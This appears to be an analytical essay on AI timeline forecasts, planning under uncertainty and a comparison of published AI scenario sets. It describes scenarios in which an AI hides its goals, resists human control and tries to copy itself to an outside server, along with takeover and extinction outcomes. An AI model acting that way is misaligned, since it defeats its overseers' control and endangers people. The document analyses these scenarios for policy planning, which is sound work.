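| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
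|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2029** | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| **2029–2032** | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| **2033–2036** | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| **After 2036** | 40% | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

Levin uses this to decide whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective each year until 2036. Without leverage, the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × 45 = 63, compared with 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for starting work immediately. With leverage, starting immediately scores 87 and the degree about 60. The decision therefore depends on the multipliers 3 and ⅓, which Levin adapted from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. He says they may be "totally wrong".

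The 44 percent in the last column is an adjusted share, not a forecast. Levin reports Greenblatt's probabilities as about 25 percent for full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50 percent by March 2031. A reader who saw only the adjusted shares could easily think Levin puts a 44 percent probability on powerful AI arriving before 2029.

### Choosing one date or planning for many

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney observes that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which offer the most impact. Some arguments favour working on short timelines, since fewer people will have time to help if AI comes early, today's knowledge is a better guide to the near future, and a person who prepares for an early date can usually switch to a later one more easily than the reverse. Others favour long timelines, because junior people will have become more senior,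 slow projects such as international agreements will have had time to finish, and a future American government may be more receptive to regulation. People who expect catastrophe may also prefer long timelines because they are "playing to their outs", which means working on the worlds where they could still succeed.

One of Delaney's arguments for working on short timelines is based on the likelihood of catastrophe rather than on tractability. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives early, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives late, with a 5 percent risk. Early arrival then accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points of total risk, even though late arrival is four times as likely. Somebody who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe therefore has reason to concentrate on the early case. The argument would fail if the risk on late timelines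 were 10 percent.

Delaney thinks the case for short timelines is somewhat stronger and tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile, meaning the date by which a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will have arrived. Because the date comes from each person's own forecast, this advice still takes likelihood into account, and two people who follow it may prepare for different worlds. Delaney acknowledges that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines by likelihood, and that someone at a leading AI company should plan for earlier dates than a high-school student, even if they agree on the forecast.

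In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) objects to reducing a forecast to a single date. He uses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, as an example. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives it only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. His forecast implies a 28 percent chance that this AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent in all later terms. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of being unprepared.

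Ord warns that uncertainty does not allow people, government ministers in particular, to pick whichever credible timeline they prefer. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that outcome credible too. The comparison suits the technology ministry especially well, because the mayor can't stop an eruption either but can plan an evacuation.

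Ord's own median for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces an August interview in which Ord kept that median but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

Ord draws two opposing conclusions from a forecast this wide. He wants governments, academics and civil society to give early arrival more attention than its probability alone justifies, because they would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected projects that take five or more years. A book, for example, takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, which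 leaves the book with 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that direct work now may have extra value because so few people are doing it, but guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt can both be right about neglect. In 2015 hardly anyone was working on scenarios where AI arrives early. If many people have since moved to short timelines, an extra person working on them now adds less than Cotton-Barratt's model implied. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the AI safety community's effort goes to each timeline. Without that analysis, nobody can say with much confidence which timelines the community neglects.

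### Whether likelihood and leverage stay separate

Most of these writers keep likelihood and leverage separate. Cotton-Barratt gives each its own symbol. MacAskill and Taylor say at the start that they are setting likelihood aside, and midway through they remind readers that a large difference in likelihood could outweigh a difference in leverage. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that funders "should focus on" timelines closer to 2035, without repeating that condition. A foundation that read only the conclusion could shift its spending without considering how likely those timelines are.

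There is less evidence about readers. Levin shows that some readers do multiply. Ord thinks that others talk past one another, because people worried about AI stress that the world could change within a few years, while more conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on his own forecast, but people hear them as rival predictions, even though the first is about what matters most and the second about probability. He also reports that many news outlets presented *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, as a sharp prediction rather than an illustration. These are one informed observer's impressions rather than survey results.

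If readers do confuse the two, the result may be the opposite of what happened at the ministry, where an official treated speed as a reason to drop a future. In the timelines literature, leverage more often makes early arrival more prominent, as when Levin's 15 percent becomes 44 percent. The likely but neglected future could then be an uneventful decade followed by powerful AI in the late 2030s, which is close to Ord's concern about long projects.

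### Arrival dates and takeoff speed

These arguments are about when AI research becomes fully automated, and they bear only indirectly on how fast AI improves afterwards. MacAskill and Taylor connect the two by expecting slower takeoffs on longer timelines, and much of their case for later dates rests on the benefits of a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and researchers more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

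Their value for each date is therefore an average over takeoffs of different speeds. Suppose a third of the takeoffs that begin in 2035 are fast, and the future is worth only 0.15 after a fast one. Taylor's 0.27 would then imply a value of 0.33 after a slow one. A funder who chose 2035 for its higher value would be relying mostly on slow takeoffs, perhaps without deciding to set the fast ones aside.

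The ministry's unit rejected a future for being fast rather than early, so the ministry would need to consider different takeoff speeds at each date. For example, it would estimate the leverage of hospital planning in a fast takeoff in 2028 and in a fast takeoff in 2040. Planning could have much more leverage in the 2040 case, even if events moved just as quickly once they began, because the ministry would have had twelve more years to prepare.

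## Should people who expect failure plan only for the worlds where success is possible?

Some people who work on AI safety expect to fail no matter when AI arrives. The expected-value argument for ignoring hopeless futures seems to imply that they should plan only for the few worlds where success is still possible, since nothing they do will matter in the others. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's best-known pessimists, argued that people who plan this way usually go wrong.

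### One convenient assumption after another

Yudkowsky thinks humanity is very unlikely to survive advanced AI, because nobody has a workable plan for aligning it. He imagines someone whose clever scheme depends on an assumption that is probably false. That person can argue that if the assumption is false, everyone will die anyway, so they lose nothing by making it. Yudkowsky objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another discouraging fact, they make the same argument again, and they don't keep count of how many assumptions they have made.

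Suppose a research group assumes that AI will be easy to align, that the leading developers will agree to slow down, and that a clear warning will come before any disaster. If each assumption has a 30 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the first leaves the group planning for 30 percent of the possible worlds, the second for 9 percent and the third for 2.7 percent. A plan with an even chance of working if all three assumptions are true has about a 1.4 percent chance overall, but the researchers may well describe its chances as even. The chance that all three are true would be higher if they tended to be true together, but it could never exceed 30 percent.

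The group might accept the 2.7 percent and carry on, since it believes nothing would help in the other worlds. Yudkowsky doubts that people know this. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because his gloomy picture was wrong in some way nobody predicted, and because people who had kept working on the real problem were ready to take advantage. A small gain in many worlds can also be worth more than a large gain in a few. A plan that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival in the 2.7 percent of worlds adds 0.54 points overall, while one that adds one point in all the other worlds adds 0.97.

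Yudkowsky also warns that a scheme that looks 40 percent likely to work in an untested field has practically no chance once you count unforeseen problems. He says its inventors tend to dismiss evidence of harm because they think "we're all doomed" without it. He bases these warnings on experience and has no data on how often people reason this way. If he is right, some AI safety researchers gradually stop believing in the futures they set aside as hopeless, as the ministry's officials risked doing.

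### Playing to outs

Yudkowsky called his alternative "dying with dignity", which he defined as improving humanity's odds of survival even when they remain terrible. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the aim for the sake of argument but finds the phrase depressing. He prefers an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and plays to win if one of them turns up, because limiting the damage each turn usually just delays defeat. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name.

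He admits that the name could encourage people to rely on "comfortable improbabilities". He advises anyone without an out to look for one rather than pretend that the next best thing will work. He also distinguishes comfortable assumptions from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so he thinks a person can reasonably work on one of them even if the others are unlikely.

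Suppose survival requires both an international treaty, which is 20 percent likely, and a technical solution. A researcher choosing between technical projects can assume that countries will sign the treaty, because every project is equally worthless without it. But if one project would also help in a world without a treaty, the researcher also has to consider the 80 percent chance that there is no treaty. The treaty's likelihood also matters to anyone choosing between technical work and campaigning for it.

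Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives a more general version of this rule. It approximates the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the chance that it then flourishes, meaning that it reaches a mostly great future. Because these chances are multiplied, someone working on one should act as if they were optimistic about the other. Suppose that, if humanity survives, flourishing is 60 percent likely in half of all worlds and 10 percent likely in the rest. Adding 2 points to the chance of survival in the first half raises the overall value of the future by 0.6 points, while adding 3 points in the second half saves more worlds but raises it by only 0.15.

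In the comments under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman objected that people working on AI, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs (the ways they could still win). Some apparent outs may not be real, and the ones people can list may be a small share of the total, so someone who plays to the known outs could ruin unknown ones without noticing. Another commenter added that if one out is that the next few turns go less badly than expected, ordinary sound play will usually beat a gamble on one card.

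Ladish replied that he knew of no outs. He was working on things that an out might require, and hoping that someone would find one. This makes his advice hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's, as he had said from the start. He worried more that pessimism stops people from looking for plans at all, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. That is one anecdote, and other commenters thought that facing the likely outcome would keep people steadier when AI arrived.

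Two further objections apply even to people who identify their outs correctly. A hundred people who each play to a different out may work against one another, for instance if some campaign to slow every developer down while others help the most careful developer race ahead. An out may also be too unlikely to justify the measures it requires. Any win in a card game is better than any loss, but a drastic measure that seems worthwhile for a 2 percent improvement in the odds of survival may not be for 0.02 percent.

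### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky places humanity near the bottom of what he calls the logistic success curve. If *p* is the chance of success and *x* is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

This curve is shaped like a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. If equal effort always adds the same amount to *x*, a small effort raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), as in Stein-Perlman's formula for leverage. The last column below shows the effect of adding 0.1 to *x*.

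| Chance of success | *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance after the same small effort |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 | 52.5% |
| **10%** | 0.09 | 10.9% |
| **1%** | 0.0099 | 1.1% |

Suppose a planner thinks there is an 80 percent chance of living in a hard world, where *p* is 1 percent, and a 20 percent chance of living in an easier one, where *p* is 50 percent. Effort aimed at the hard world scores 0.8 × 0.0099, or about 0.008, while effort aimed at the easier world scores 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Effort should go to the easier world first because it does about six times as much good there, even after accounting for that world being only a quarter as likely.

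But if the chance of success in the hard world is 10 percent, effort there scores 0.8 × 0.09, or 0.072, and the hard world ranks higher. The two worlds tie when *p* in the hard world is about 6.7 percent. Nobody has a track record of estimating humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI, so two people who agree that the odds are poor could easily fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A planner who would rather think about the easier world can justify it just by writing 1 percent instead of 10, and nobody could prove the figure wrong.

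The estimate of likelihood also matters, but how much depends on *p*. If the chance of success in the hard world is 1 percent, that world deserves the effort first only if it is more than 96 percent likely, but the threshold falls to about 74 percent if the chance of success there is 10 percent.

A community can protect itself against this kind of error by dividing its effort. If returns diminish logarithmically, as in many models of cause prioritization, it should divide its effort roughly in proportion to the scores. It would then devote about 14 percent to the hard world if *p* there were 1 percent, and 59 percent if *p* were 10 percent. So even on the assumptions most favourable to the easier world, the example doesn't support planning for that world alone.

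### Log odds, averages and unequal influence

The unit of measurement can also change the answer. Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds, partly so that people can see progress when the chance of survival is tiny. Log odds rise whenever the probability does, so averaging the probability over both worlds and then converting to log odds leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The ranking changes if a planner converts to log odds before averaging. The same effort adds equally to the log odds in each world, so the hard world would score 0.8 and the easier one 0.2. One of Ladish's commenters suggested that playing to outs may fit standard expected-utility theory better than maximising log odds does. Yudkowsky himself treats log odds as a short-term guide and says that the probability itself matters in the long term.

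A planner who knows only the average chance of success can also misjudge how much difference effort will make. Forethought compares two campaigns for a city council bill, each with an even chance of success. In one, the councillors are undecided. In the other, they will follow a mayor who has already taken a side, but the campaigners don't know which. Lobbying seems more useful in the first case because the result in the second is nearly settled.

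In Forethought's model, the expected gain from a little effort is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) − *v*, where *m* is the planner's average estimate of *p* and *v* is the variance of that estimate. In the original example with the hard and easier worlds, *m* is 10.8 percent, so *m*(1 − *m*) is 0.096. Subtracting the variance, 0.038, leaves 0.058, the sum of the scores for the two worlds. A planner who knew only that success was 10.8 percent likely would overstate the value of extra effort by about two-thirds.

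The model's weakest assumption is that equal effort moves the log odds equally everywhere. Forethought warns that the effect of effort on the log odds varies enormously between problems, and that even a very low chance of success doesn't imply a small effect. In the example, effort in the hard world would achieve as much as effort in the easier one if it moved the log odds a little over six times as much. That could happen if hardly anyone had worked on the hard world and the most useful first steps had not been taken. The curve also treats success as all or nothing, so it fits a question like human survival much better than the ministry's question of how many hospitals will keep running.

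### How near the bottom of the curve?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover, even if the communities working to prevent it stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought the first AI systems with roughly human abilities might be easy to align. They could then outnumber misaligned systems and help people with safety research and monitoring.

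Karnofsky considers three main objections: that AI might improve too quickly after reaching human level, that human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions, and that a few misaligned systems might do overwhelming damage even if outnumbered. He thinks each is less than 50 percent likely to be right. Yudkowsky's multiplication applies here too, since Karnofsky's hopeful picture needs all three to be wrong. If each had a 40 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the hopeful picture would have about a 22 percent chance of surviving all three. That is much less reassuring than "each is probably wrong" suggests, but still far from the bottom of the curve.

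The first objection is about a fast takeoff, which Karnofsky doesn't treat as hopeless. He accepts that only months might separate human-level AI from far more capable AI, but thinks human-level systems could do a lot of useful work in that time. He was optimistic partly because developers in 2023 trained models with little reinforcement learning. He expected this to change for the worse, and developers have since relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily.

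If Karnofsky is right, people who expect trouble can plan for the likely world, because success is possible there. Many ordinary activities would help, including security work, standards and good relations with regulators. He suspects that some researchers prefer to believe that only a miracle can save humanity because they would rather do research than deal with public relations. That suspicion fits MIRI less well now, because MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

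More recently, *Have we already lost?* (2026) asks whether disaster from AI has become both likely and effectively outside the AI safety community's control. Its answer, written in April, is no. It argues, among other things, that most people building AI don't want to die, that American voters distrust the technology, and that government safety institutes have survived and in many cases grown. These points suggest that people still have some influence, though they don't show how much. A commenter on an earlier part of *Have we already lost?* disputed the question itself, because other people may still be able to control a future that the AI safety community can't.

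### A bet on slow timelines

An August 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of future children, explicitly recommends playing to outs. It proposes producing much more intelligent people who could solve alignment or find another way to avoid disaster. These people would need 15 to 20 years to grow up, and the *FAQ* concedes that the work would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. It argues that very short timelines leave few outs unless alignment is easy, and that this low tractability is a reason to give them lower priority.

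The *FAQ* does keep likelihood in its calculation. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and would cause a catastrophe if it arrived before the world was safe. The chance that it first arrives between years 40 and 50 is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. Making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 therefore cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, the same ten-year gain would cut the risk by about 1 point.

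Both figures assume that the project would eventually succeed and that more work now would bring success forward by a decade. If the chance of both were only 10 percent, the gains would fall to 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points. The *FAQ* calls the 10 percent annual rate "extremely aggressive", but that rate implies a median arrival date almost seven years away, slightly later than METR's median for the related milestone of nearly complete automation of AI research. The *FAQ* separately argues that confidence in short timelines is unjustified, and a reader who rejects that argument should lower the estimated benefit sharply. At 20 percent a year, bringing success forward by a decade would cut the risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, even if the project were certain to succeed.

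## Do published AI scenario sets leave out fast takeoff and locked-in races?

If the ministry's unit had borrowed a published scenario set instead of writing its own, it would probably have found a future much like the one it dropped. Most of the prominent AI scenario sets include very rapid progress, and most include a race that nobody stops. But few include estimates of how likely these futures are, and some offer little advice on what to do about them.

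### Six scenario sets compared

Two of the sets come from Britain. Officials wrote the first, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science)'s *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023 for an AI safety summit, and GO-Science replaced it with the second in June 2026. A third set, from Canada, is Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. It describes five scenarios that about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed at a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

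*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from a team at MIRI, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The other two sets are the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios and *AI 2027*, a story with two endings by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors.

The table follows these rules:

- A set includes a fast takeoff if at least one scenario has one and makes clear that it takes only months or less.
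- A set includes a race no one stops if developers or states keep racing throughout at least one scenario. This is a weaker test than a locked-in race, because a story in which nobody stops a race doesn't show that nobody could have.
- Likelihoods count only if they are probabilities for the scenarios themselves.
- The rule of selection is whatever the authors say it was.
- "Partly" means that the authors mention the feature but leave out something the rule requires.

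| Set | Fast takeoff | Race no one stops | Likelihoods | Stated rule of selection | Advice for the hard futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GO-Science, written 2023, published April 2025** | Only as a "wildcard" outside the five scenarios | Partly: countries cooperate little in four of the five | None | Coherence, then an expert vote | General steps, such as improving AI skills |
| **Government Office for Science, June 2026** | Partly: AI improves itself rapidly, but over an unstated period | Yes | None | Revision of the 2023 set, with one scenario added for balance | Exercises for departments to run themselves |
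| ***AI 2027*, April 2025** | Yes | Yes, in one ending | None for either ending | The authors' best guess at each step, plus a more hopeful branch | None |
| ***AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, May 2025** | Partly: superintelligence comes soon, at no stated speed | Yes, in two scenarios | None | Possible government responses, some taken from other writers | Research questions for every scenario |
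| **Centre for Future Generations, July 2025** | Yes | Yes | None | Consistency, plausibility and relevance | Stories for policymakers to test plans against |
| **Cass-Beggs and da Mota, workshop 2025, published 2026** | Yes, in three scenarios | Yes | None | Novelty for security policy, with a preference for extreme and neglected futures | Specific measures for each scenario |

These six sets were hand-picked, so they can't show what share of all scenario sets include these futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite others, including sets from RAND and the OECD, and outsiders can't count the sets that companies and ministries keep private. People who worry about fast takeoffs are also more likely to publish scenarios about them. The six sets aren't independent either. The MIRI team and the Canadian authors both cite *AI 2027*, and the MIRI team based one of its scenarios partly on essays by Leopold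 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

### How self-improving AI moved into the British scenarios

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for its 2023 scenario set. It started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how much countries cooperate. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations.

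The team then tested each outcome against every other to find combinations that made no sense. Experts thought, for example, that highly capable AI fitted best with control by big technology companies, since it would probably need enormous amounts of data and computing power. They thought it also fitted with weak international cooperation, because it might set off an arms race. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

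The procedure included no instruction to drop futures that Britain couldn't influence. The vote is the hardest step to interpret, since an expert might find a scenario interesting partly because ministers could act on it.

None of the five scenarios was an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every task. GO-Science made this a wildcard, its term for radical outcomes that were "possible, but not likely" by 2030, so it was set apart for its likelihood rather than for policymakers' leverage over it. GO-Science added that the effects could be so large that policymakers might want to test their plans against it anyway. But a department that tested its policies against only the five main scenarios would not have considered one.

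By 2026, the Government Office for Science had moved self-improving AI into its main set of scenarios. It wrote the new set to catch up with rapid AI progress, citing METR's finding that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time had grown from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It sorted the scenarios by AI progress, which slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one, called "Take-Off".

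In Take-Off, automated AI research leads to rapid rounds of self-improvement. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States has merged its top AI companies into a public-private partnership, and China is close behind. The leading American system developed its own goals during training, including resisting human control, and it hides them. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss such concerns because they fear losing the race. By 2030 the system controls critical infrastructure, and its nominal supervisors approve recommendations they barely understand.

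This future is frightening, but it isn't quite a fast takeoff in the sense used here. The scenario leaves out how long AI took to get from human level to its 2030 level, and by then AI has large advantages over experts only in certain fields, so a health official could read it carefully and still picture a change that takes years.

The 2030 horizon also leaves out later takeoffs. A scenario that stopped in 2030 would show only slow or steady progress even if an intelligence explosion followed in 2032. The Government Office for Science partly fixes this by giving each scenario a short outlook to 2040. In the outlook for one of the two scenarios with continued progress, full automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. Even in the mildest scenario, a breakthrough after years of slow progress could catch institutions unprepared. So a department that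 plans for the mildest scenario still has some reason to think about a later takeoff.

### Which futures the authors did leave out

GO-Science left largely pleasant futures out of its 2023 set because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require new government policies, and the scenarios assumed that the British government would introduce none. GO-Science made that assumption so that policymakers could test new ideas against the scenarios, but admitted that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

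Both British sets are therefore baselines that show what might happen if the British government takes no further action. Readers could mistake them for forecasts, as many did with the climate pathway RCP8.5. The error would probably be smaller for takeoffs and races, because these depend less on British policy than on what happens in the United States and China.

The 2026 set includes a happier scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which allies agree on safety standards, most workers keep their jobs and the economy booms. The Government Office for Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a reasonable aim for a set that every department will use, but it is unrelated to how likely the scenario is.

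To make room, the team merged two of the 2023 scenarios into Take-Off on the grounds that they overlapped (an annex lists the changes). Both had highly capable AI, but in one it was unpredictable and anyone could download it, while in the other a few companies controlled it. Take-Off keeps the unpredictability of the first and most of the central control of the second. As a result, no scenario in the new set combines the most capable AI with open access. "Open Frontier", the scenario with the most open access, has the least capable AI. The set no longer includes a future in which criminals can download something like the Take-Off system, though nobody has argued that such a future is unlikely or hopeless.

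The Canadian set has the opposite bias. Cass-Beggs and da Mota made 30 combinations from five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose mainly extreme combinations because these are harder to handle and people usually neglect them. Superintelligence by 2030 is one of the five speeds, but it appears in three of the set's five scenarios. Two or more developers control the superintelligent systems in one of these, a single developer does in another, and nobody does in the third.

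They left out the speed of progress that would put AI at human level, but no higher, in 2030. They reason that superintelligence would soon follow AGI, because developers could immediately run many copies of the AGI at high speed. The set therefore lacks a slow takeoff, in which AI stays near human level for years, and this could matter as much to a planner as a missing fast takeoff. Their decision to leave it out depends on a disputed claim about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level.

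The authors consider three of their five scenarios unlikely. One is a stall in AI progress, which they include to mark the lower end of the range. In the other two, superintelligence arrives soon and people control it. The authors doubt that people could, but they include these scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome. Anyone who read only the list of scenarios would miss these doubts.

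### Races with an exit

Several published scenario sets include races that nobody stops, but they also tend to suggest ways out. *AI 2027* splits into two endings after evidence emerges that the leading American company's AI is misaligned. A Chinese rival is only months behind, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the committee decides to continue, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, retrains its systems to be safer, keeps its lead and takes part in an eventual deal with China.

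Much depends on that one decision, so the race isn't locked in for the committee's members, though it might be for almost everyone else. The authors wrote the grim ending first and added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They recommend neither course and give no probability for the committee's choice. A reader can't tell whether they included the second ending because it could easily happen or because the story would otherwise offer no hope.

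*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes a race in two of its four scenarios. In one, the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. In the other, governments mostly leave companies alone, and the companies race one another. In the third scenario, countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The MIRI team prefers the fourth, in which countries build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development, and later use it.

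The team rates the dangers within each scenario as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values or rulers become permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings describe how bad each scenario would be if it happened, not how likely it is. Elsewhere, the team describes Light-Touch as similar to the present and as the default, and mentions a US national project as one of the likeliest departures from the current course. It nevertheless focuses mostly on the halt, because it thinks that is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. The team has chosen to work where success seems possible, but it has not dropped the likelier futures. Its roughly 400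 research questions include how to reduce racing between nations and how an American project could recognise that it had become too dangerous.

The Canadian authors are less sure how a race would end. In one version of their "Hypercompetition" scenario, the United States and China each control a superintelligent system and neither can safely attack the other. The two countries might settle into a stable standoff, or one might miscalculate and start a catastrophic war. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise countries without leading AI companies to start building agreements that the two powers could join later. That advice assumes that a race nobody can stop today might be stoppable in a few years.

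The race in Take-Off comes closest to being locked in. States behave recklessly because even a small lead might let a rival disable their defences, and Britain and other middle powers have lost much of their influence. But the scenario assumes that Britain adopts no new policies, and it doesn't cover which agreements the two leading powers might have accepted. None of the six sets shows that a race could not be stopped.

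### What readers can do with the hard futures

The two British sets mostly leave the planning to their users. GO-Science named three steps that would help in every 2023 scenario: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and cooperating more with other countries. Only cooperation would be much use in a race, and none of the three would help a hospital get through a sudden takeoff.

The Government Office for Science describes three exercises for departments in 2026. They can choose the future they want and work backwards from it, test a policy against all five scenarios, or ask how an unexpected shock would affect their plans. During these exercises, the Office asks teams what Britain can control and what it can only influence. It is better to ask this now than when selecting scenarios, because the difficult future is already included and a team that thinks nothing can be done about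 it has to explain why.

The guidance for testing policies could still put the hard futures at a disadvantage, because it suggests that departments might favor actions useful in more than one scenario. This counts against preparations for a single scenario, as does a similar rule at the chemical company Alchemy. Take-Off is the only one of the five scenarios in which the leading AI hides its goals from the people running it, so a measure that helped only against such a system would get low priority.

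The Government Office for Science includes a case study in which Britain's Department of Health and Social Care tried the 2026 set. The department did nearly the opposite of the ministry's unit. Its staff assumed AI would become highly capable, and kept Take-Off and the two scenarios in which progress continues. They dropped the two in which progress slows because they thought the important question for health care was how Britain would use and govern advanced AI rather than whether it would exist. They also extended each scenario further into the future to put the health system under more strain, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible.

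This is a single case, but it shows that officials who can't prevent a takeoff don't necessarily ignore it. However, a planner can keep a scenario and still lose the part that seems hardest to act on. The uncertainty about security originally included whether AI would stay under human control, but the department reinterpreted it as whether governance could manage risk without making Britain less competitive. It compared the scenarios by their effects on things such as patients, staff and fairness. These are sensible questions for a health department, but they would let a team discuss Take-Off without asking what hospitals should do if the AI running their systems turned against them. The case study doesn't show whether the department missed that question, or which plans it changed.

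Cass-Beggs and da Mota give much more specific advice and deliberately ignore whether it is politically feasible today. They point out that the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine each made policies acceptable that had recently seemed impossible. This is a strong objection to filtering by today's influence, because a government may have far more influence after a shock if somebody has prepared a plan.

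They divide their measures into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. For an uncontrollable superintelligence, the bets include international agreements to prevent its creation, emergency shutdown plans and backup systems that don't need computers. They argue that governments may need to start on both groups immediately, instead of following the usual approach of carrying out the first and only preparing the second. They call the cost relatively modest but don't estimate it, and a government with a limited budget would still need to know which bets to fund first.

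The workshop also showed that people can feel powerless even when an exercise requires them to discuss a hard future. One group considered a world in which only China had superintelligence, and some members called it the worst thing that could happen. When someone asked what Canada should do if political changes in the United States weakened the alliance, some participants suggested it would have to "hope to be on their good side". The group on uncontrollable superintelligence doubted that anyone could imagine all the risks, yet it produced a long list of preparations. Some were drastic, such as destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, which participants recognised would cause mass starvation.

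### The complaint that extreme futures get too much attention

Some critics think AI scenario writers give fast takeoff too much attention. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably change the world as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Each step has its own obstacles, so a laboratory breakthrough may take years to affect a hospital. They expect people to keep control of AI largely by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

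On this view, planning around superintelligence can do harm as well as waste time. A government that feared an uncontrollable system might let only a few companies build powerful AI. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, the government would have concentrated power and weakened competition without any benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

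Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint applies strongly to some of the six sets. Every scenario from the MIRI team assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive within a decade or so, and both endings of *AI 2027* include superintelligence. The Canadian set has just one scenario in which progress stops, which its authors call unlikely. The complaint applies less to the Government Office for Science, whose economic assumptions cover most of the dispute. Companies adopt AI about as fast as electricity in its mildest scenario, as fast as the internet in the second, as fast as smartphones in the third, and faster than any earlier technology only in the last two. The health department, however, removed the two slowest cases and so dropped the futures that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most realistic.

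Evidence on adoption partly supports them. The Government Office for Science reports that only about a quarter of British firms use AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees at those firms do. But individuals have adopted it quickly, with ChatGPT's weekly users rising from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Slow adoption by ordinary firms is weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because a takeoff could begin inside a few AI companies that already use their own systems heavily. It is better evidence about how soon a takeoff would affect the rest of the economy.

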